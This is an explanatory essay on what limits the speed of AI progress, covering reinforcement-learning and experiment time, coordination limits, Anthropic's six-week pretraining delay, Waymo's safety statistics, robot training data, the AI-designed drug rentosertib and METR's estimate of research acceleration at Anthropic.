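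Reinforcement learning has a different minimum time, because a model has to finish an attempt at a task before it can learn from the result. If an attempt takes ten minutes and training needs 1,000 updates in a row, the attempts alone take a week. With eight-hour attempts, they take 11 months. More chips allow more attempts at the same time, but they do not make each attempt much shorter. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by training the model on attempts made by a slightly older version, though these are less useful if the model has changed a lot since. This part of training is likely to get longer as developers move to tasks that would take a person days, unless models also work faster.

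Experiments form chains too. A test at a thousandth of GPT-4.5's scale takes about nine days on 1,000 chips, so ten of them in sequence take three months. A company can save time by running the follow-up tests for every possible outcome in parallel. If each test has two possible results, it can run the first test, both versions of the second and all four versions of the third at once, which takes seven tests instead of three but a third of the time. A chain of ten would need 1,023 tests. Researchers with good judgement need fewer, because they can guess most results in advance and prepare for only a few outcomes.

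The last stage of AI research may be the hardest to speed up. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes research as a small test, then a larger run of the best result, then a check on whether the gain is useful in practice. AI can learn to predict the larger run's results from the small test because those results come back quickly, but practical usefulness is harder to measure. In ronbodkin's model, AI that beats top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027 if its judgement of usefulness improves as fast as its other research judgement, and in February 2029 if it improves a sixth as fast. The slower rate is an assumption, so the 20-month difference shows how much the model's arrival date depends on this stage and doesn't predict the actual delay.

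Some safety testing has become much shorter. OpenAI worked on GPT-4's safety for six months before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's newer models had only days. Commercial pressure explains part of this, and companies can lengthen testing again whenever they choose. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June.

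A company's staff can use a new model before customers can, so delaying its release to customers need not slow research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) therefore proposes a minimum wait before staff may use a new model for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems with more capable models appear only when many copies work together or when one works for a long time. Developers could register early versions with an auditor and test them while training continues, so some of the wait would overlap with training.

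### Why twice the research need not bring twice the progress

A second car factory with the same equipment as the first doubles output, but a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, builds an economic model on this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

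Standard growth models already allow for some duplication, through the exponent λ described earlier. If λ is one half, 100 times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make progress 1,000 times as fast. The formula has no upper limit, which Trammell finds implausible. However many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

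Trammell's model therefore adds an input called parallelization technology, which covers whatever helps people or machines divide a project, work on it at the same time and put the results together. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which lets a single project use more compute at once. In the model, useful research effort equals the supply of researchers and equipment or the amount parallelization technology can coordinate, whichever is smaller. Trammell thinks such methods usually kept up with the supply of researchers in the past, when it grew slowly. They might not keep up with an AI workforce that doubles every few months.

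In Forethought's toy company, the AI workforce doubles each time efficiency doubles, and each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Suppose that only a limited number of AI researchers can usefully work at once, and that this limit starts at the size of the current workforce.

| Growth of the limit per doubling of efficiency | Months for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
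| 2-fold or more | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | the limit has no effect |
| 1.7-fold | 2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 | progress accelerates more slowly |
| 1.5-fold | 2, 2, 2, 2 | progress is steady |
| 1.3-fold | 2, 2.3, 2.7, 3.1 | progress slows down |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. In the third, automation may still raise the growth rate once, but growth does not keep accelerating. The rows differ only in how fast the limit grows. We cannot tell which row applies from data on past research inputs and efficiency gains, because those data come from a time when, in Trammell's view, a lack of researchers usually mattered more than the limit. If efficiency has historically grown more slowly than research inputs, an explosion on fixed inputs is impossible in Trammell's model, as it is in the standard models. If efficiency has grown faster, whether an explosion is possible also depends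 on how quickly coordination improves, which hardly anyone has studied.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and records of experiments immediately and a new copy needs no training. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a great deal, but only once. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The limit applies only to the number of researchers, so progress can still speed up if each AI researcher becomes more intelligent.

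Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but doesn't estimate how long coordination might delay it. Researchers could estimate the delay by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and deadline, for example in the NanoGPT speedrun, and seeing at what size the agents mostly repeat one another's work.

### What eight times as much code implies

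Anthropic reported that its active contributors each added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what this implies for the speed of research. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI had sped up only coding, and that researchers now divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

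If coding became eight times as fast and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law implies that researchers would work 1.8 times as fast overall. They would also write only 1.8 times as much code, because the law applies to a fixed mix of coding and other work. Even infinitely fast coding could only double their code output. So if researchers write eight times as much code, and each line is worth as much as before, they must have changed how they work and now use more code for each idea.

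Kwa therefore used the substitution formula, with coding and other work as the two inputs. Here σ measures how well code replaces other kinds of research work, not how well labour replaces compute. His equations give these results:

| σ | Speed of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed of researchers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17 percent | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 percent | 2.8 times |
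| 2 | 4.8 times | 83 percent | 2.9 times |

The estimate of the overall speedup hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because it has to be consistent with the eightfold rise in code output. If code is a poor substitute, coding must have become extremely fast, leaving researchers most of their day for everything else. If it is a good substitute, a smaller gain in coding speed is enough, because researchers spend more of their day on it. The share of time they originally spent on code matters more. With σ at 1, researchers who used to spend a third of their time on code would now be exactly twice as fast overall.

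Others at METR disagree with Kwa, mainly about whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI systems tend to write longer programs for the same purpose. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines. AI systems also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that the real increase might be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold, which would make researchers only 1.6 times as fast in the middle row of the table. People may also choose to code because it has become more fun. Developers in the same trial were about 20 percent slower with AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

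Kwa replies that longer programs cannot explain most of the recent increase. AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output per person then more than tripled in the next six months. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 times as fast, though anything from 1.6 to 2.8 seems defensible because nobody outside Anthropic can check how much of the new code was useful.

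Researchers who work faster still have to share the same chips. Under a rule that Kwa takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, if researchers worked 2.8 times as fast and compute stayed the same, progress would be 1.8 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace.

### A six-week delay and its two or three days

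On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) presents the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as one of several voluntary steps to slow AI development to a safer speed. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its parameters from theft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic may extend the delay.

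The next day the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published its own estimate of the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The six weeks are the delay to the start of one training run, and the two or three days are how much later AI reaches a certain level of ability. The second delay would be as long as the first only if all other work had to wait for the run, and at Anthropic most of it does not. Smaller-scale research continues. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note that this research will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all. Existing models keep writing code and running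 experiments. Anthropic can also improve them with more reinforcement learning, which raised the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models without any gain in pretraining. When the run starts, researchers can apply whatever they discovered in the meantime.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for a company that pauses larger training runs and later resumes them. The company may catch up to where it would have been without the pause, or it may continue at the old rate and stay behind by the full length of the pause. AI Impacts expects an outcome in between. A loss of two or three days out of 42 is very close to catching up completely.

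That result depends on the model's assumptions about AI progress. According to ronbodkin, the model assumes that compute grows by about 180 percent a year regardless of AI progress, so new chips keep arriving during a pause. It also assumes that AI systems quickly get better at choosing experiments, and its median forecast has AI overtaking top experts in nearly all fields by July 2027. If new abilities depend more on large pretraining runs than the model assumes, the real delay would be closer to six weeks. There is some support for that view. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that OpenAI's history of its pretraining loss shows pretraining improving much faster over the past year or so.

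The same group has modelled other ways to slow AI down. One is to make a company wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next. Anthropic is trying this with a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law that requires perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate of the effect of another option, a 15 percent cap on the share of compute that companies may use to make AI more capable.

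| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | superintelligence | 126 days |
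| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities | the intelligence explosion | about a year |

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week postponement because it applies to every new model and delays its use in research, which slows the feedback loop. Gould and Bostock still find the effect modest, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The cap has the largest effect because it leaves less compute for all experiments, so researchers cannot work on something else while they wait.

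Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a company can lose its market lead if its next flagship model arrives six weeks late, even when its research has hardly slowed.

Outsiders cannot easily check either figure. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on their later training anyway. techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, though it accepts that something was postponed. In an October document for investors, where false statements carry legal risk, Anthropic had already said it was delaying a new model by more than a month.

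## Where tests in the physical world set the pace

Anthropic could continue most of its research during its six-week delay because AI research takes place almost entirely on computers. Physical tests still matter to the argument from scarce resources because they may slow both the work of improving AI and what people achieve with it.

Physical tests hardly affect how fast chatbots and coding agents improve. These systems learn from text and graded tasks, and the main physical limits on their developers are chip factories and power plants. Cars and robots have to learn from real streets and objects, so physical tests slow both the AI and its use. In medicine, the software that proposes a new drug can improve as fast as other software, but testing the drug in patients still takes time. Mathematics and programming need almost no physical tests, either to improve the AI or to use it.

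### How many miles show that a car is safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving one mile without a death is *R* = 1 − *F*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *R*<sup>*n*</sup>.

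Suppose that driverless cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers. They might still drive a long way without killing anyone, by luck, but the chance of this falls with every mile. Once it reaches 5 percent, a clean record shows with 95 percent confidence that the cars are no worse than people. The distance needed is the *n* for which *R*<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, or

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*).

When *F* is tiny, ln(1 − *F*) is approximately −*F*. *F* is 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup> and ln(0.05) is about −3.0, so *n* is 3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google, which had 55 self-driving cars at the time, had covered 1.3 million miles in six years.

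The figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death the cars would need about 435 million miles, and with two about 578 million. Stronger claims need far more driving, while claims about more common events need less:

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars no worse than people, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
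| The cars' true rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Cars 20 percent better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before they released them.

### What Waymo's miles have shown

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 without waiting for such proof. Waymo (2023) reported in February 2023 that its cars had driven their first million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, according to Waymo's safety data. The project took more than 13 years to reach the first million miles and less than three and a half to add the next 270 million. Its cars now drive over 4 million miles a week.

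That does not settle the question about deaths. Two people died in crashes involving Waymo's cars in 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona, and a pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In San Francisco, a human driver caused a pile-up that hit an empty Waymo, according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026). But the human death rate in the RAND calculation includes every death, whoever was to blame. If Waymo's deaths are counted the same way, the two before July 2026 raise the required distance to about 578 million miles. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a death in a crash between a Waymo and another car counts fully against Waymo's miles, while the national rate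 spreads each death over the miles of all the vehicles involved. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury.

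The company made these comparisons itself, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second figure varied between cities, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

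Another often-quoted figure is less reliable. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Part of that drop may come from a 2025 change in federal rules. Before the change, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage as a crash.

All these results come from places with mild weather. The cities in Waymo's data get hardly any snow, and its comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven few miles on freeways. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the cars are probably much safer than people in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today".

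Developers can accumulate test miles faster by running many cars at once. Waymo's fleet now covers in 16 months the distance that the hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would cover in 12.5 years. The obstacles are therefore mainly the cost of the fleet and permission to use it, rather than steps that must happen one after another.

Frequent software updates make this harder. Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software, because splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for each. To collect 275 million miles with a single version, Waymo would have to leave the software unchanged for over a year. Instead, it relies on a safety review before each release and later uses the road data to check that the reviews work.

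Waymo opened its public service without proving that it was safe, so the need for that proof cannot explain why opening took 11 years. Most of the delay presumably came from the difficulty of making the cars good enough, including the slow process Narayanan describes of accumulating experience with unusual situations. The need for physical experience therefore slowed the development of this AI, while the statistical test has mostly limited how confident anyone can be about its safety.

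### Why robots have so little to learn from

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, but robots have no comparable archive. Millions of people fold laundry every day, but nobody records their finger positions and grip force. A robot needs such records to connect what its cameras see with what its motors should do.

The most direct way to make recordings for training robots is remote operation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the images and movements. An hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's time, and usually an hour of a robot's. The recordings also work best for the kind of robot used to make them, because another kind may have longer arms or a different hand.

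The start-up Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had gathered 270,000 hours of data on handling objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about a billion hours to read 18 trillion tokens of text, the most that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would use under the 20-token rule. At 10,000 hours a week, the company would take almost 2,000 years to collect that many. The comparison is crude, since an hour of video contains far more raw information than an hour of reading, and a robot that clears tables does not need to know everything on the web. But it does show that robotics companies have to find other sources of data or learn much more from each hour.

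Simulation is the cheapest alternative to testing on real robots. A computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, faster than real time, and none of them breaks. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to handle a Rubik's Cube using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The researchers kept changing the simulated cube's size, the friction and other conditions so that the hand would learn to cope with variation, including the differences between simulation and reality. The real hand still solved only about 20 percent of the hardest scrambles.

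Simulators are good at rigid bodies, so simulated practice works well for walking. They are worse at cloth, liquids, soft food and how a fingertip slips on a wet glass. Small errors in simulating these add up over a long task, and a robot can learn tricks that work only because the simulator is wrong. Developers therefore usually mix simulated and real data. Nvidia said in March 2025 that it had generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours, and that adding them to real data improved its robot model's performance by 40 percent compared with using real data alone.

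Video of people at work is another source of training data. It is plentiful and shows real objects, but it does not record motor commands or forces, and human hands differ from robot hands. Companies now pay people to wear cameras while they work, and use software to track their hands. In *EgoScale* (2026), a team led by Nvidia trained models on up to more than 20,000 hours of first-person video. Error in predicting hand movements fell steadily as the team added video, and models with lower error also did better on a real robot.

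Generalist AI had found a similar pattern in its own data in 2025. Larger models trained on more hours predicted movements better, along a smooth curve like the scaling laws for text, while its smallest models stopped improving. Physical Intelligence, another start-up, tested in 2025 whether a robot could tidy homes it had never seen. With training data from about 100 homes, the robot did nearly as well as a version that had practised in the test homes. Only about 400 hours of its data came from mobile robots doing housework, and the rest came from other robots, the web and people's spoken instructions. This is some evidence for Cotra's view that skills learned where data is plentiful can reduce the practice needed elsewhere.

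These results suggest that robotics can improve with scale much as language models did, and that a lack of data has held it back more than a lack of good methods. But the companies chose their own tests, and a model that predicts movements well can still fail at a physical task, such as carrying a plate without dropping it.

Measuring a robot's success rate also takes physical work. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an update has raised the rate from 90 to 95 percent. The developer needs about 430 attempts with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At five minutes per attempt, that takes 72 hours of robot time, and someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. Ten robots could finish in a working day, so physical testing makes robotics research more expensive but need not make each cycle very long.

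### A drug that AI designed in 18 months

Medicine has the clearest example of AI speeding up one part of a project and leaving the rest almost unchanged. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, started work on it at the end of 2019. Its software analysed papers, patents and data from scarred tissue, and ranked the proteins a drug might act on. The top candidate of its kind was an enzyme called TNIK, which existing treatments do not target. A second program then proposed molecules to block TNIK.

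Insilico Medicine took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate, according to its paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico Medicine (2026) gives 2.5 to 4 years as the usual time for early drug discovery, and the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives 3 to 5. Insilico also says its projects now reach this point in 12 to 18 months on average, after making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules each. Better choices of molecules therefore reduced the number of experiments at this stage.

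After that, the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's timetable for the last stages, in which the dates after September 2026 are planned.

| Stage | Period | Months | Shorter than usual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From target to drug candidate | end of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 | yes, by 1 to 3.5 years |
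| Further laboratory work and Phase 1 | to April 2023 | 22 | no clear sign |
| Phase 2a, up to publication | to June 2025 | 26 | no clear sign |
| Preparing Phase 3 | to September 2026 | 15 | no clear sign |
| Enrolling 320 patients | to November 2028 | 26 | no |
| Treating the last patients and analysing the data | to December 2029 | 13 | no |
| Application and approval | to September 2030 | 9 | no |

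The whole path would take just under 11 years, compared with about 12 to 14 without the time saved on design. Amdahl's law limits how much more time faster design could save, because the other steps would still take just as long. Even if AI had produced the molecule in a single day, approval would come only 18 months sooner, in the spring of 2029.

The company needed each later stage to learn something it could not learn by analysing existing data. The Phase 1 trial tested whether 78 healthy people tolerated the drug and how their bodies processed it. Phase 2 trials began in China and the United States, according to GEN, a biotechnology news site. The Chinese trial treated 71 patients for 12 weeks in four groups of only about 18 people each. Patients who took the highest daily dose all at once could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo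 could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

That difference is promising, but some of it may be luck because the trial had so few patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The trial's main purpose was to test safety. AJMC, a medical news site, reported that the investigators called for longer and larger trials in patients from around the world.

The Phase 3 trial is meant to provide part of that evidence. Insilico Medicine announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose, in what it calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug developed using generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, a design Proffitt calls surprisingly traditional.

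Finding the patients is expected to take more than twice as long as treating each one. The plan has about 50 hospitals, each enrolling on average one new patient every four months. More hospitals could shorten this stage, and AI might help to find suitable patients, so some of the delay comes from money and organisation rather than biology. The year of treatment cannot be shortened in these ways, because it takes a year to observe a drug's effects after a year of use. Kelly described this kind of limit in "Thinkism".

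Researchers could also look for an early sign that predicts the later result. Insilico will measure proteins in its Phase 3 patients, partly to learn how the drug works and which other diseases it might treat. If changes in some protein after a few weeks reliably predicted lung function a year later, future trials could be shorter. But the company has to complete a full-length trial first to establish that.

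### More ideas than laboratories can test

Insilico's experience raises the question of whether AI is producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them. In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The report, by Codreanu and colleagues, concludes that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

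The scientists were judging their own work, and two of the three organisations behind the survey develop or sell AI. The answers still fit the argument from scarce resources well, because a backlog grows only when ideas arrive faster than people can test or discard them. But science can speed up even as the backlog grows. A laboratory that used to have ten ideas a month and test eight might, with AI, have 20 and test ten. Its backlog would then grow by ten a month instead of two, but it would finish 25 percent more tests.

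Choosing ideas well can raise that further. Suppose that one idea in ten is right. If the laboratory tests ten of its 20 monthly ideas at random, it makes one discovery a month on average. If AI can first rule out half of the wrong ideas without losing any right ones, 11 ideas remain, two of them right. Testing ten of these yields an average of 1.8 discoveries, nearly twice as many from the same number of experiments. The survey does not show how often AI helps scientists choose in this way, but 25 percent of respondents did shrink their backlog.

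People can often test every idea in mathematics and software, because a computer can check the results. A program called a proof checker, for example, can confirm that each step of a formally written proof follows from the last. A wrong attempt uses some computing time and harms nobody. Reinforcement learning relies on the same checks, so easy checking improves the AI as well as its results. AI has advanced fastest in these fields, and in 2026 it settled several famous open problems in mathematics.

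The cost of checking is probably not the only reason, since the web also contains a great deal of code and mathematics to learn from. But the differences in checking time are enormous:

| What someone wants to know | Test needed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Does a change speed up training in the NanoGPT contest? | 100 runs on eight chips | 2.5 hours |
| Does an update raise a robot's success rate from 90 to 95 percent? | 860 attempts | 3 days on one robot |
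| Does a new method help a large language model? | two runs at a thousandth of GPT-4.5's scale | 9 days |
| Do driverless cars kill no more people than human drivers? | at least 275 million miles | 16 months for Waymo's fleet |
| Does rentosertib work over a year? | 320 patients | 39 months |

A researcher who needs each answer before asking the next question could ask more than 3,000 questions of the first kind in a year. AI research itself, in the third row, falls between mathematics and medicine. Its large experiments take days, which is longer than checking a proof but far less time than treating a patient.

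### Whether better choices can replace tests

The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a good reasoner needs fewer experiments and can often replace a slow one with a quick one. The cases above support this where researchers search among many possibilities. Insilico needed at most 200 molecules to find a candidate, and robots learn some of their skills in simulation. Waymo can also learn about safety from injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, so it needs about a seventieth of the miles.

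Substitutes for a slow test depend on assumptions that only the slow test can confirm. Injuries are a good guide to deaths only if the cars don't have some rare flaw that kills people without first causing many lesser injuries. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and found that its software would have avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These figures depend on how accurate the simulation is, and past crashes between human drivers cannot include mistakes that only a computer would make.

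Once a search has produced one car or one drug, researchers have to confirm that it works, and better choices help less. The amount of evidence they need depends on chance variation and on how large the benefit is. Kalra and Paddock's formula shows how strongly the size of the benefit matters. To have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that driverless cars cause fewer deaths than people, a company would need roughly these distances:

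| True reduction in the death rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 215 billion |
| 20 percent | 11 billion |
| 50 percent | 1.1 billion |

Drug trials follow a similar rule. If a drug's effect is twice as large and patients vary as much as before, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect it. More intelligence can therefore reduce the testing needed to confirm that something works, both by making it much better and by planning the test more cleverly. A trial of a very effective lung drug might need 80 patients instead of 320, and hospitals could enrol them in about six months instead of 26.

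The need to detect rare harms limits how far such a trial can shrink, however well the drug works. The calculation is the same as for driving. If 320 patients took a drug and none had a particular side effect, doctors could be 95 percent confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 107. With 80 patients, the limit would be about one in 27.

Society also decides when the testing has to happen. Waymo collected nearly all its evidence while carrying paying passengers, but Insilico cannot sell rentosertib until its trials are over. If regulators let patients buy promising drugs earlier and tracked the results, AI-designed medicines would reach people sooner, but more patients would take drugs that turn out not to work.

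## How fast AI has progressed under these limits

Most AI research doesn't require testing on patients or roads, so the recent pace of AI progress is mainly a test of the limits imposed by chips, data, experiments and waiting time. Progress sped up twice despite these limits, first in 2024, when developers began to train models to reason, and again at Anthropic after October 2025. People disagree about how much of the second speed-up came from AI systems doing research and how much came from extra computing for experiments.

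### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR's time horizon for AI tasks began to grow 40 percent faster that October.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares how well several curves fit four measures of AI ability. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, which Epoch AI built from a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

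AI agents could do little research in 2024, so they cannot have caused this. Developers had found new uses for their chips: more reinforcement learning, and longer answers in which a model reasons step by step. That supports the view that people find ways round a bottleneck. But gains of this kind may not last, because a new use of compute can grow quickly only while it is small. If a company spends 1 percent of its training compute on reinforcement learning and increases the amount tenfold a year, reinforcement learning will take up all of that compute after two years. From then on, it can grow only as fast as the company's total compute.

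*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued that if reinforcement learning was driving progress, developers could probably keep expanding it at the same rate for little more than another year. It also argued that if longer answers were the main cause, progress would soon return to its pre-2024 pace.

Progress may have sped up again with Anthropic's next models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on the company's version of the capability index in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. *Over eight months of progress in two* says that an eight-point gain had previously taken about six months. The size of the apparent speed-up depends on where the new trend begins. Starting it at Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. Starting it one model later gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or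 4.28-fold, but that figure depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered four explanations for the score that spring. It might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. Models might have learned general skills that help with tasks of any length. Or AI might already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Todd found the fluke and the extra training compute most plausible. Anthropic's staff said that Mythos made them four times as productive, but Todd preferred an estimate of 1.6 times, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He suggested watching, among other signs, whether the next one or two big models were also above the old trend.

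### What METR found at Anthropic

Limits on computing, data and physical testing did slow AI progress, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

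METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's index rose before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the comparison includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's previous estimate, which left out the newest of these models, was lower, at about 1.7, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

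METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs may have kept growing, but not at a faster rate. METR's findings therefore count against both explanations Todd preferred in the spring.

METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

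When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A simpler possibility is that the other companies have sped up less. The 1.9 figure describes one company, and nobody has had the same access to its competitors' internal models.

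The index may also not reflect progress on all kinds of work. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and not to messier work. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that can be graded this way. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

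### How much faster researchers would have to work

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It cannot yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

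In informal polls and interviews, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such self-reports are hard to trust, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed.

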